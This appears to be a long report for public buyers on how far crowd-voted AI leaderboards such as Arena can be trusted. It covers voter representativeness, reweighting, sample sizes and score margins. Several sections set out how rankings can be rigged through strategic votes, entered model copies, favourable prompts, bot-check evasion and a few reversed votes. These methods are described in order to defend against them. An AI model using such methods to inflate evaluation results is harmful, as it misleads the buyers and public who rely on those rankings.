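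Careless votes are hard to detect because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and no time limit. Agreement among the students was mostly little better than chance. A site that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would lose many thoughtful voters. It might do better to look at how each person ranks the models over many votes, because people tend to agree more on these overall rankings.

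### Copies, prompts and the Borda count

In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues published the most extensive study of manipulation so far. They used about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models to test three ways to raise a target model's rank. The first was to vote strategically, including in comparisons between other models. The second was to enter copies of models that the target tends to beat. The third was to choose prompts on subjects or in languages that suit the target, and then vote honestly.

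| Method | Most that the researchers added | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting, calculating the effect of each vote | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic voting by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Entering copies | 10 copies of one model | 15 places |
| Choosing favourable prompts | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | both of the above | 45 places |

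These are the largest gains, and most models moved less. Copies usually raised a model by one to seven places. When the researchers combined copies with favourable prompts, only nine models rose more than ten places. But with the more thorough voting method, 23 of the 55 models rose more than ten places, and moving up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

Adding favourable prompts is the hardest of these methods to call cheating. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian, using real votes from the dataset. A site could notice a sudden increase in Hungarian prompts, but it would have more trouble noticing a less obvious group. The researchers also found gains of up to 14 places when they sorted prompts by features such as creativity and mathematical content.

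The study traces these weaknesses to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Arena's voters never rank all the models, but earlier research found that when people's tastes differ, the Bradley-Terry model in effect combines their preferences the same way.

Suppose three of five voters prefer model B to model A, and the other two prefer A. B wins by 3 points to 2. Now A's developer enters C, which is similar to A but slightly worse. A's two supporters rank the models A, C, B, and B's three supporters rank them B, A, C. A now gets 2 points from each of its supporters and 1 from each of B's, for a total of 7. B gets 2 points from each of its supporters and none from A's, for a total of 6. A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Collecting more votes wouldn't fix this,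 because the result isn't due to chance.

One remedy is to give 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. In the example, A would get 3.5 points and B about 3.67, so B would win again. The Pacific island nation of Nauru votes this way, and Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections. Political scientists have found that tactical voting and tactical nominations work in Kiribati but seem much less effective in Nauru.

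Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea to AI rankings. Their version reduced the largest gain from entering copies of a model to 8 places, down from 15, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. It would therefore prevent the largest jumps but not the small ones that could decide a tender. To limit the effect of prompts that favour a particular model, they suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight.

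The study has important limits. The researchers worked offline, so nobody tried to stop them. Strategic voting also requires an attacker to recognise models, and the researchers' software recognised proprietary models much less reliably than open ones. A developer also can't enter a copy of a rival's proprietary model, even if that copy would help most.

The dataset was also far smaller than Arena's main ranking. The researchers found that the number of votes needed to move a ranking grows roughly in proportion to its total votes. By that rule, 10,000 votes in their data correspond to about 920,000 in the text ranking of November 2026, and 2,000 correspond to about 185,000. Smaller rankings are much easier to move. Some of Arena's specialised lists have had only about 100,000 votes. The French government's ranking had about 250,000 votes and reactions in February 2026, and visitors could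 contribute without an account.

### What has happened on the live site

None of these studies documents a real campaign of rigged votes on Arena. In January 2025, Arena said in the paper by Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is weak evidence that none had occurred, because a careful attacker would look like an ordinary voter, and the statement is almost two years old.

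In at least one live test, in October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated prompts to Arena and got past its bot checks every time. They voted "tie" in each comparison to avoid helping any model. A fifth of the answers came from two models that their developer released two days later, which suggests that Arena was showing these models unusually often. A developer who knew when its own model was being shown more often could rig votes for it with less effort.

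Arena has since strengthened its filters. In July 2025 it reported that its filter for repeated prompts removed about 10% of votes, and that less than 4% came from conversations in which someone tried to identify a model. Many of those people were probably just curious. Its filter for odd voting patterns, added that September, should help with careless voters but may do less against an attacker who votes normally most of the time.

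All the real cases involve developers, who mostly stayed within Arena's rules. Meta tested dozens of versions and entered one it had tuned for voters. Both tactics were cheaper and safer than rigging votes, and a company could admit to them afterwards. Officials should therefore worry first about which models developers enter, although rigging votes would become more tempting if contracts depended on rank.

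### Defences an official could demand

Before giving a ranking any weight, a public body could ask its publisher for several things:

- **Fresh votes on the right model.** The score should use only votes cast after the model's release, on the same version and settings that the supplier is offering.
- **A record of private tests.** The publisher should say how many versions each developer tested, and preferably how they scored.
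- **A check for copies.** The publisher should recalculate the ranking without near-identical models and report any place that changes much.
- **Balanced prompts.** The publisher should show whether the order holds when each language and subject counts equally.
- **An outside audit.** An independent auditor should see all the votes, including those the publisher removed, and test the site's defences against bots and repeat voters.

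Some of these measures have drawbacks. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they have to log in, so stronger checks on voters could change whose preferences the ranking records. Counting only fresh votes would leave new models with wide margins of error for a while. A publisher might also refuse to make the changes, since a single tax office has little influence over a company with millions of users.

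Without the publisher's help, the office can require bidders to declare how many versions they tested and whether they paid anyone to vote, and exclude those who lie. It can also use the ranking from a date before it announced the tender, when nobody could have been rigging votes to win that contract. Using an earlier date works less well for an office that buys every year, because suppliers will learn to prepare before the announcement.

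No defence will stop a rich attacker from hiring hundreds of people who vote for its model when they recognise it and otherwise vote like everyone else. The office can make this less worthwhile by using the ranking only to find candidates and letting any other supplier ask for a trial, because the attacker would then be paying a lot for a place in a test that it could get for free.

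## Whose preferences are counted

Honest votes on the right model can still mislead the tax office if the voters' preferences differ from those of the people who receive its letters. People decide for themselves whether to visit Arena, what to ask and whether to vote, and each of these decisions can make the voters less representative of the public. Survey researchers call this self-selection.

People who visit a website to compare chatbots are probably more interested in AI than most people. They write their own prompts, so a visitor who asks only about Python contributes only Python comparisons to the ranking. Fradkin and colleagues point out that Arena's data reflect decisions both to use the site and to vote, but there seems to be no study of how visitors who vote differ from those who leave without voting.

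Some people also vote far more than others. In the votes from 2023 and 2024 that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the total. That is roughly 60 to 70 votes each, against two or three for everyone else. (The data identify a voter only by a scrambled network address, so a few of these "voters" could be whole offices or universities.)

### What is known about the voters

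Arena's public votes don't include the voter's age, job or country. The only clue to a voter's background is the language of the prompt, according to Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. They looked at votes on 23 models from April to July 2025, in the four most common languages:

| Language of the prompt | Votes | Share of these votes |
|---|---|---|
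| English | 26,172 | 71% |
| Polish | 4,842 | 13% |
| Russian | 3,530 | 10% |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 7% |

These aren't shares of all Arena votes, because the count leaves out every other language and 30 of the 53 models. Even so, the order suggests that the votes don't represent the world's AI users. Polish had almost twice as many votes as Chinese, and Spanish, Hindi and Arabic didn't reach the top four.

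The mix on compar:IA is simpler, with 89% of prompts in French and most of the rest in English. Science and technology make up 18% of the topic labels, education 14%, and law and justice 3.5%. Termignon and colleagues suspect that heavy use in schools and universities explains the academic slant. The slant may increase, because Pix, a national platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course. Pix expects more than 1.5 million students, many of whom will never have received a letter from a tax office, to use the site in 2026. By comparison, the site had about 300,000 visitors in its first sixteen months.

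The team also says that its users tend to be interested in AI already, and that people on such sites may write short prompts to test the models instead of doing real work. It doesn't know users' ages or occupations because it doesn't ask, both to protect privacy and to make voting easy. It may add optional questions about these later.

### How reweighting works

If a site knows who its voters are, it can correct for having too many of one kind by reweighting. This means counting some groups' votes more and others' less, so that the weighted mix of voters matches a target population.

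Suppose 60% of group one and 40% of group two prefer model A to model B. Group one might be people who use chatbots at work, and group two everyone else. If group one casts 80% of the votes, A wins:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

But if group one is only 20% of the population, A should lose:

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%

The site gets from the first result to the second by counting each vote from group one as a quarter of a vote and each vote from group two as four votes. On Arena's scale, A goes from 42 points ahead of B to 42 points behind, although no voter's preference has changed. That 84-point swing is almost three times the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

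Reweighting requires knowing which group each voter belongs to and having reliable figures for the groups' shares of the population, usually from a census. It also requires enough votes from the smaller group, because those votes carry most of the weight after reweighting. With 1,000 votes in the example, reweighting makes the margin of error about 1.8 times as wide. Neither Arena's public data nor compar:IA identifies which group each voter belongs to.

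Reweighting also can't make the voters in a group typical of that group. A 75-year-old who compares chatbots for fun may have little in common with other 75-year-olds, and counting her vote four times doesn't change that. Reweighting can't represent a group that casts no votes, and it doesn't change the prompts. Even a perfectly weighted sample of the public could still be voting on poems and travel plans rather than the tasks that matter to a regulator or public buyer.

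### Studies that recorded who was voting

A few projects have recruited people and asked about their backgrounds. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues ran an early one, PRISM, in late 2023 and described it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to fill in a survey and then hold about six conversations each with a selection of 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. The British and American participants roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity.

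The models are long out of date, but the study showed how much a ranking can depend on who votes. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. This could be partly because people in different places ask about different things. But people who typed practically the same question, such as "Does God exist?", still disagreed about the answers.

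Kirk and colleagues also ran a simulation that comes close to a public purchase. They drew a small group of Americans at random, let the group's favourite model become everyone's model, and checked how well the rest of the sample liked it. They repeated this many times with different kinds of group:

- Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that people in general liked less.
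- Groups of 100 men tended to pick worse models for the whole sample than representative groups of 100 did.
- Groups of 100 white people picked slightly better models for the sample as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't white.

The last result is awkward for anyone who judges a model by its average score, because the average rose while a minority lost out.

When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others, they rated it highest only 45% of the time. That is still well above the 25% expected by chance, and a model can beat every rival head-to-head without being most people's first choice. Newer figures from Fradkin and colleagues suggest that using one model for everyone has a real but modest downside. They estimate that 53% of Arena's English-language users would be better served by a different model from the one that is best for the average user. Yet giving each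 user their own best model would produce an answer they preferred only 55% of the time.

### HUMAINE and the effect of age

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe the largest study of this kind, HUMAINE, in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters. They recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, with quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then picked a winner overall and on four narrower questions.

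The researchers reweighted the results using a statistical model that gives each AI model a baseline score, plus an adjustment for each group that likes it more or less than average. Suppose an AI model does 30 points better with the young, 30 points worse with the old, and no differently with people in between. If 25% of adults are young and 40% are old, its score falls by 4.5 points (0.25 × 30 − 0.40 × 30). This method doesn't need enough voters for every combination of age, ethnicity and party, but it assumes that the adjustments simply add up, so it would largely miss a preference that only older Black voters shared.

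Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of this must be chance, since many of the 28 models had overlapping scores. But the quota groups were of similar size, so chance alone doesn't easily explain why the differences were about twice as large for age. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55.

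This may help explain why a Mistral model led the first French ranking. HUMAINE's young voters were British and American, so a site with many students might favour Mistral for reasons unrelated to France. That is only a guess, because the two rankings involved different Mistral models and most school pupils are under 18.

HUMAINE covers only two countries and had no quotas for sex, education or income. Its participants had all signed up to do paid studies online, which excludes people who avoid computers, even though public bodies such as tax offices have to write to them too. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner, so a representative crowd can't judge safety from an ordinary chat any better than Arena's crowd can.

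### Scale AI's Showdown

The training-data company Scale AI launched a rival to Arena called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Its voters are contributors who get free use of leading models and are occasionally asked to compare two answers. They can decline before seeing either one. They come from more than 100 countries and vote without pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). The company verifies its users and allows each person one account, so it knows far more about them than can be learned from Arena's public data. It offers separate rankings by region, profession and age.

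The user figures in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) don't support the claim on the company's website that the ranking is "globally representative". About 89% of users have attended college or are attending now. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. Asia accounts for 32% of users, though well over half the world's people live there, and 65% of prompts are in English. The report describes adjustments for the length, formatting and loading time of answers, but none for who voted.

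Showdown does spread influence more evenly than Arena did in 2023 and 2024, with people who made fewer than 20 comparisons accounting for 95% of its votes. It also has a conflict of interest. Meta, whose Llama models Showdown ranks, invested $14.3 billion in Scale, according to OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, a summary of the Bloomberg article. There is no sign that Meta benefited, since Llama 4 Maverick shared 12th place out of 13 at launch.

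### Arena's votes by language

Khalaf and colleagues wanted a method that would protect smaller groups of voters without anyone having to decide how much each group should count. They started from the maximal lottery, an older method that gives each model a probability of being chosen instead of a rank. The probabilities are set so that no single model would beat the lottery's pick more than half the time. If one model beats all the others, it gets 100%. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, each gets a third. A developer gains nothing by entering a clone of its model, because the copies share the original's probability.

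The ordinary maximal lottery pools all the votes, so a large group can still outvote a small one. Suppose English speakers prefer model A to model B by 60 to 40, Polish speakers prefer B by the same margin, and most votes are in English. The lottery always picks A, which wins only 40% of the time against B among Polish speakers. Khalaf and colleagues' "robust" lottery chooses the mixture of models whose worst result in any group is as good as possible. In this example, it picks A half the time and B half the time, which wins at least 45% of the time in both languages against either model.

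On the pooled Arena votes, the ordinary lottery assigned all the probability to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread it over four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The researchers calculated the probabilities from 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest. The language group with the worst result did better under the robust lottery, and the group with the best result did slightly worse.

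Their most striking figures are weaker evidence. For the five pairs of models that divided the languages most, they report "reversal" rates of 42% to 47%, meaning the chance that two randomly drawn voters belong to language groups with opposite preferences. When the languages form two camps, this rate can't exceed 50%, and it depends on the size of the camps, not on how strongly they disagree. It is also based on very few votes. Chinese, Polish and Russian voters all preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4, while English voters preferred Claude, but the Chinese result came from 5 votes and the Russian from 10. If voters in every language were evenly split on a pair, the three smaller groups would still all land on the opposite side from English about one time in eight, so some of the 253 pairs were bound to show this pattern by chance.

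A tax office is unlikely to pick a model at random to answer each letter, but it could use the lottery's winners as a shortlist. It could also use different models for different languages. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to give a separate set of winners for each task, language or group of users.

The different crowds agreed on the top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It won the ordinary lottery on Arena's votes, came first in HUMAINE, and led Showdown until Scale adjusted for style, which moved it down to fourth. The three contests had different entrants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that who votes affects the winner less than the order further down. That is somewhat reassuring for an office looking for candidates, but not for one that awards more points for fifth place than for tenth.

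### Citizens, staff or the people who bear the errors

Reweighting requires choosing a target population, and statistics can't determine which choice is right. In the example with two groups, A wins among the site's users and B wins among the public, and both results are correct.

When a regulator licenses a model, the natural group to survey is all citizens, because the decision applies to everyone and the regulator acts in their name. Weighting responses to match the census gives each person an equal say. For an assistant that only civil servants will use, it is better to survey the staff, because they know the work and will notice what slows them down. But staff may also like a tool that saves them an hour a day even if its mistakes affect other people.

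This is the argument for listening to the people who would suffer from an error. If they are a small group, counting every vote equally does little for them. Suppose 5% of the people who get tax letters struggle with official language, and 90% of them prefer model B because its letters are simpler. If 53% of everyone else prefers model A, A still wins with 51% of the total vote. The tax office would do better to report the small group's result separately and reject any model that does very badly with that group. Unless it recruited extra voters from the group, it would be relying on a handful of votes, as the language study did.

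Some people affected by a model wouldn't be voters under any scheme, such as a taxpayer whose details a chatbot gives to someone else. Kirk and colleagues question whether every preference should count, since people can want things from a model that harm themselves or others.

The office should announce which population it has chosen before it sees any results. An official who could set the weights afterwards could often choose ones that produce a preferred winner, and still defend them as fair.

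Unlike a voting site, the office has the addresses of the people who get its letters. If it sets up its own panel of taxpayers, it could invite a few hundred of them at random, much as some patient surveys choose whom to ask. Some would ignore the invitation, so there would still be some self-selection, but the office could see which groups hadn't replied. The cost needn't be high. At HUMAINE's rate of £9 an hour and about 15 minutes per comparison, 1,000 comparisons would cost £2,250 in pay.

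### When a buyer wants skilled voters

A buyer may reply that it doesn't want a representative crowd. A ministry choosing a coding assistant for its programmers should care what programmers think, and the general public's views would only add noise. Even for everyday uses, people who have tried many chatbots may notice faults that a beginner would miss. Chen and colleagues found slight support for this. Votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than votes from less experienced people in the same month. This shows that the experienced voters were harder to please, but it doesn't establish that their judgments were correct.

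The reply has merit, but it doesn't justify relying on a ranking whose voters are unknown. Arena's voters may well be skilled at using chatbots, but that doesn't mean they know tax law. A buyer who wants experts has as much reason as anyone to ask who voted. The restricted sites that the compar:IA team is considering would suit such a buyer much better than an open site.

Experts can also be poor judges of what other people will understand. A tax inspector may find a letter clear because she already knows the rule it explains, so the tax office should let taxpayers judge whether the letter is clear.

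## How large a gap must be to mean anything

Even if the right people vote honestly, the tax office still has to decide whether the difference between two scores is large enough to act on. According to 凤凰网, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking for the week to 29 November 2026 with 1,527 points. Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520, third place had 1,512 and tenth had 1,501.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts each gap into an expected win rate. The last column below shows how many decisive votes between the two models a new test would need to confirm that the higher-ranked model is ahead.

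| Places compared | Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th and 8th | 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 |
| 1st and 2nd | 7 | 51.0% | 19,300 |
| 1st and 3rd | 15 | 52.2% | 4,200 |
| 1st and 10th | 26 | 53.7% | 1,400 |
| 1st and 27th | 44 | 56.3% | 500 |

In early September, Claude Fable 5 held first place with 1,507 points, 2 more than Claude Opus 4.6, according to 凤凰网. A tender that gave extra marks for first place that week would have rewarded Claude Fable 5, although voters would be expected to prefer it to Claude Opus 4.6 only about 503 times in 1,000.

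### Where the sample sizes come from

The last column assumes two common standards. The test should wrongly find a difference between equal models only 5% of the time (5% significance), and it should detect a real gap 80% of the time (80% power).

Luck typically moves a win rate from n votes up or down by 0.5/√n. That is 5 percentage points for 100 votes and half a point for 10,000. To meet both standards, the true lead over 50% has to be about 2.8 times this typical error (1.96 for the significance, plus 0.84 for the power). Calling the lead d, the number of votes is

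n = (2.8 × 0.5 / d)² = 1.96 / d²

For a 15-point gap, d is 0.0216 and n comes to about 4,200. A gap half as large needs four times as many votes. (Ties narrow the published gaps. Among decisive votes alone, the 15-point gap would be nearer 19 points, and about 2,700 votes would be enough.)

HUMAINE paid its participants £2.25 a comparison. At that rate, 4,200 votes would cost about £9,500 and 237,000 would cost about £530,000. Few offices would pay the larger sum to find out which of two models people prefer 50.3% of the time.

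### Votes against common opponents

Gemini 4 Carbon had received only 4,255 votes in total by the end of November, and just some of those came from comparisons with Argon. A direct test of its 7-point lead over Argon would need more than four times that total in votes between the two models.

Arena also uses indirect evidence, such as how Carbon and Argon each did against Claude. Indirect evidence takes more votes because the errors in both sets of results add up. Matching the precision of 1,000 direct votes would take 2,000 votes between Carbon and Claude and another 2,000 between Argon and Claude. But those votes also help rank Claude, and two models usually have many opponents in common. compar:IA cites the use of indirect evidence as an advantage of the Bradley-Terry model, especially for models that have rarely been compared directly.

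Carbon's score had a margin of ±10 points and Argon's ±5. If the errors in the two scores are roughly independent, the margin for the gap is the square root of 10² + 5², or about 11 points. Carbon could therefore be anywhere from 4 points behind Argon to 18 points ahead, which means its win rate against Argon could be between 49.4% and 52.6%. We can't tell from the votes which model people prefer, but a large difference is unlikely.

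With less data, a large difference remains possible. If two models have equal scores with margins of ±25 each, one could still be about 35 points ahead, enough to win 55% of the time. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, warns against reading such a tie as proof that two models are equally good, since it may only mean that too few people voted.

### How many pairs are too close to call

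Lee looked at 34 pairs of models in older Arena data, each with at least 200 decisive votes. Most were easy to separate. In the median pair, the better model won about 82% of the time, and 26 votes would have been enough to detect that. But in six pairs, or 17.6%, neither model won more than 60%. The median pair in this group split about 57 to 43 and needed around 500 votes. (Lee requires 90% power, which raises the numbers by about a third.)

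A model needs a lead of about 70 points to win 60% of the time, so by this standard every pair in the table above is close. The 17.6% is a poor guide to the current ranking because it comes from only 34 pairs, and the models in that older data were much further apart than today's leaders. Lee found the same problem in other kinds of voting, where 14% of comparisons between image models were this close, as were 41% of those on BigCodeArena, even though its voters can run the programs.

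Lee proved that sending more votes to the most revealing prompts doesn't make results much clearer when the difference between two models is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, as it usually is on Arena. Changing the prompts can help more. Results varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions, than on Arena, where the variance was about 1.5 times as large. The tax office might get a similar benefit by testing only on tax letters, but it would still struggle with very close contests, since the closest pairs on MT-Bench needed nearly 1,900 votes.

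Lee advises starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes and using the result to estimate how many more are needed. If model B wins 28 of 50, its lead over 50% is 0.06, and the formula for 90% power gives 2.63 / 0.06², or 731 votes. This estimate is very rough, because 28 wins in 50 is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 42% to 70%. The office might need only 70 votes, or more than it could ever collect. A pilot is better for spotting large differences, which the office should care about most.

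### Why places move more than scores

A model's rank can be very uncertain even when the margin of error on its score is fairly narrow. In compar:IA's table of 16 June 2026, the model in fifth place had 1,131 points from 2,221 votes, but its true rank could have been as low as 23rd. The top model's true rank could have been as low as eighth.

One reason is crowding, as in the middle of Arena's table. The models from sixth to 23rd place had between 1,130 and 1,094 points, so adjacent models were only about two points apart on average. The other reason is that the rivals' scores are uncertain too. If every score had a margin of error of 18 points, the fifth model's true score could be as low as 1,113, and any model listed above 1,095 could have a true score above 1,113. That includes every model down to 21st place.

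Where scores are far apart, a model's rank can be fairly certain even if it has few votes. The model in 110th place had only 65 votes, but its rank interval covered no more than nine places, compared with 23 for the model in fifth place.

Arena's narrower lists show the same thing. On one, the leader had a margin of ±19 points from 1,022 votes and a rank interval from first to 13th. On another, the leader had a wider margin, ±25 points from 605 votes, but its rank interval ran only from first to third because the model in third place was 39 points behind.

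Small changes in score can therefore cause large changes in rank. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 24th place to 29th in one week in November when its score dropped from 1,485 to 1,482, a change smaller than its margin of ±8 points (凤凰网). Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered the ranking in fifth place on 3 August with 1,496 points, 13 behind the leader (凤凰网). Five weeks later it was 22nd with 1,480. Anyone who had shortlisted the top ten in its first week would have included it.

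A tax office that considered only the top thirty models would also have had trouble, because its choice between Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.3 would have depended on which week's table it used. Claude Opus 4.8 was 27th with 1,482 points in the table that 凤凰网 published on 16 November. It was missing from the next week's list, which appears to stop at 30th place, and returned a week later in 30th with the same score. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 30th in the middle week, also with 1,482 points, and was missing the week after.

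### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes would have to be removed to change the leader. The study's software estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and recalculates all the scores to check whether the order has changed.

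In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap first and second place. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

The two decisive votes were losses by second-placed GPT-4-1106-preview to much lower-ranked models, Vicuna-13B (43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th). Removing those two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview first. In the Bradley-Terry model, unexpected results move scores more than expected ones. A loss by a model with a 95% chance of winning counts nearly twice as much as a loss in an even contest (0.95 against 0.5).

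The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers searched for the two most influential votes, and chance would almost never remove exactly those two. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games also changed the top team in a ranking based on NBA results. The top two AI models were versions of the same OpenAI model and had almost equal scores, so it hardly mattered to users which came first. But the order would matter in a tender that gave extra marks for first place, because the losing bidder could point to the two votes that decided the contract.

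On MT-Bench, where experts judged the answers, it took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader. The researchers think expert judges and carefully chosen questions are the likely reason. MT-Bench also had only six models, which may have been further apart.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding votes and reversing them. On the same 57,477 votes, they could change the leader by reversing three, removing five or adding nine. Reversing a vote is the most efficient because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. (The earlier study needed to remove only two votes, perhaps because the teams handled ties differently. Both numbers are upper limits, since neither method always finds the smallest possible set.)

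The researchers also tried a stricter test, which counted a change in ranking only if the lower model's whole confidence interval ended up above the higher model's. This required changing 13 times as many votes on average, though in some of the seven datasets, changing less than 5% of the votes was still enough. Changing up to 30 randomly chosen votes barely affected the overall order.

A rule that gives a large reward for a tiny gap is therefore a bigger risk than a few careless clicks, which are unlikely to reorder the whole ranking. Such a rule also makes the result easier to rig.

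### What the published margins leave out

Arena's margins of error allow for chance in which votes were collected. One common way to calculate them, named on a chart from LMArena (2025), is bootstrapping. A computer repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the recorded ones and recalculates the scores. The spread of those scores gives the margin. But the computer can only redraw votes that people have already cast, on prompts they have already written.

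If the mix of prompts changes, a model's score can move outside its interval even though the model hasn't changed. In May 2026, for example, Arena began counting votes from converted chat sessions. A model that handled long, hard prompts well could have risen as a result, and the intervals from April wouldn't have accounted for that.

The usual calculation also treats each vote as independent, but some people vote dozens of times. Someone who likes long answers will probably favour them every time, so 60 votes from that person carry less information than one vote each from 60 people. Even a slight correlation among all the votes can matter in a close contest. Lee calculates that detecting a 55% win rate takes 1,051 independent votes, or 1,174 if every vote has a correlation of 0.0001 with every other. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes would be enough, because they would always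 carry less information than 1,000 independent votes.

That is an extreme case, as if all the voters had just read the same news story. Lee found almost no sign that votes on the same prompt depended on each other, but that check wouldn't detect one person's habits across many different prompts.

The margins of error also can't show whether a single score summarizes a model well. Suppose two models have equal scores, but one wins 60% of their contests on tax questions and the other wins 60% of those on poems. More votes would narrow both margins, but a tax office still couldn't see from the scores that the first model wins more often on tax questions.

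These errors have no standard size, so an official can't add 10 points to every margin to cover them. The best check is whether the order holds on another date, in the relevant language and on the closest available list of prompts.

### Gaps that are real but too small to matter

With enough votes, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. In the table of 18 November, Arena gave the model in 149th place 1,414 points and the one in 156th place 1,409. Each had more than 120,000 votes and a margin of error of ±2 points, so their ranges didn't overlap. The first model is very probably better liked, but its expected win rate against the second is only 50.7%.

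A gap is statistically significant if luck alone is unlikely to explain it. It is practically significant if it is large enough to affect what the buyer should do, which depends on what else the buyer would have to give up. Arena's table of 22 November put Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,502 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1,498. The median task cost $0.46 with the first and $0.01 with the second (Arena). Even if the 4-point gap were certain, an office that chose Claude would pay about 46 times as much for a model that people should prefer 50.6% of the time. The gap is not a reason to buy Claude, though the office might have other reasons, such as better results on its own letters.

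Before it looks at the scores, the office should decide how large a gap would matter. It might, for example, decide to pay more only for a model whose letters people preferred at least 55 times in 100, which corresponds to a gap of about 35 points.

### Large gaps usually last

Arena's defenders can rightly reply that most of these problems concern close contests, and that large gaps are stable. Claude Opus 4.6, in its standard setting, scored 1,498 in July (凤凰网), 1,498 in early September and 1,496 in late November. Its rank fell from fourth to 13th over those months because stronger models arrived, so its score was a much better guide than its rank to the model's own performance.

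Lee found something similar for individual pairs of models, whose win rates after the first 50 votes had a correlation of 0.93 with their final win rates. A model's rank can also be certain when the scores on either side are far enough away. On a list of 13 models that LMArena published in December 2025, the third model was 37 points behind the second and 22 ahead of the fourth, and its rank interval contained only third place.

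A 200-point gap means a 76% win rate, and neither luck nor a few odd votes could plausibly explain it. An office that saw such a gap between two candidates would have good reason to ask what was wrong with the lower one. But suppliers will usually bid with their strongest recent models, whose scores are close together. The ranking can therefore help the office avoid a model that most people dislike, but it can't do much to distinguish between the bids with a serious chance of winning.

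### A rule for ties

A simple rule is to treat two models as tied if their confidence intervals overlap. In the table for the week to 29 November, Gemini 4 Carbon's interval ran from 1,517 to 1,537. It overlapped those of Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder, so four models would share first place. Claude Opus 5.5, at 1,501 to 1,513, would lead a second group that included the rest of the top ten.

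This rule is cautious. Carbon led Neon by 15 points, and the margin of error for that gap was about 13, so a test of that pair alone would find a significant difference even though their intervals overlap. If two models are truly equal and have the same margin of error, the rule wrongly separates them only about 0.6% of the time instead of 5%. The extra caution is useful in a table with 90,951 possible pairs, where a 5% error rate could produce thousands of false differences.

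The rule needs two more details to be workable. The office has to say that each group starts with its highest-scoring model, because Muse Wonder's interval overlaps both Carbon's and Opus 5.5's, but those two don't overlap each other. It should also set a maximum margin, such as ±10 points, for any model that receives marks for its place. Otherwise a new model with few votes could tie with much stronger ones just because its score is uncertain.

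Treating models as tied also doesn't eliminate narrow cut-offs. Muse Wonder's interval overlapped Carbon's by a single point, and a company just outside the top group would have reason to complain. American health insurers have similarly sued over star ratings that narrowly missed a threshold.

Cut-offs do less harm in a shortlist, where the office can include models whose rank is uncertain. It could take every model whose rank interval includes 30th place or better, rather than just the top thirty. On 18 November, that would have meant 50 models. Only 15 of them had intervals entirely within the top thirty, and there weren't enough votes to tell whether the other 35 belonged there.

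For any use of the ranking, the tax office could write the rule like this:

- Before looking at the scores, choose the smallest gap that would matter, such as 35 points.
- Treat one model as better liked than another only if the gap is at least that large and their confidence intervals don't overlap.
- Treat all other pairs as tied, and use other evidence to choose between them.

Under this rule, the models ranked 2nd to 15th in Arena's table of 22 November all tie with the leader, because the 15th was only 34 points behind.

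## What a public buyer needs to know

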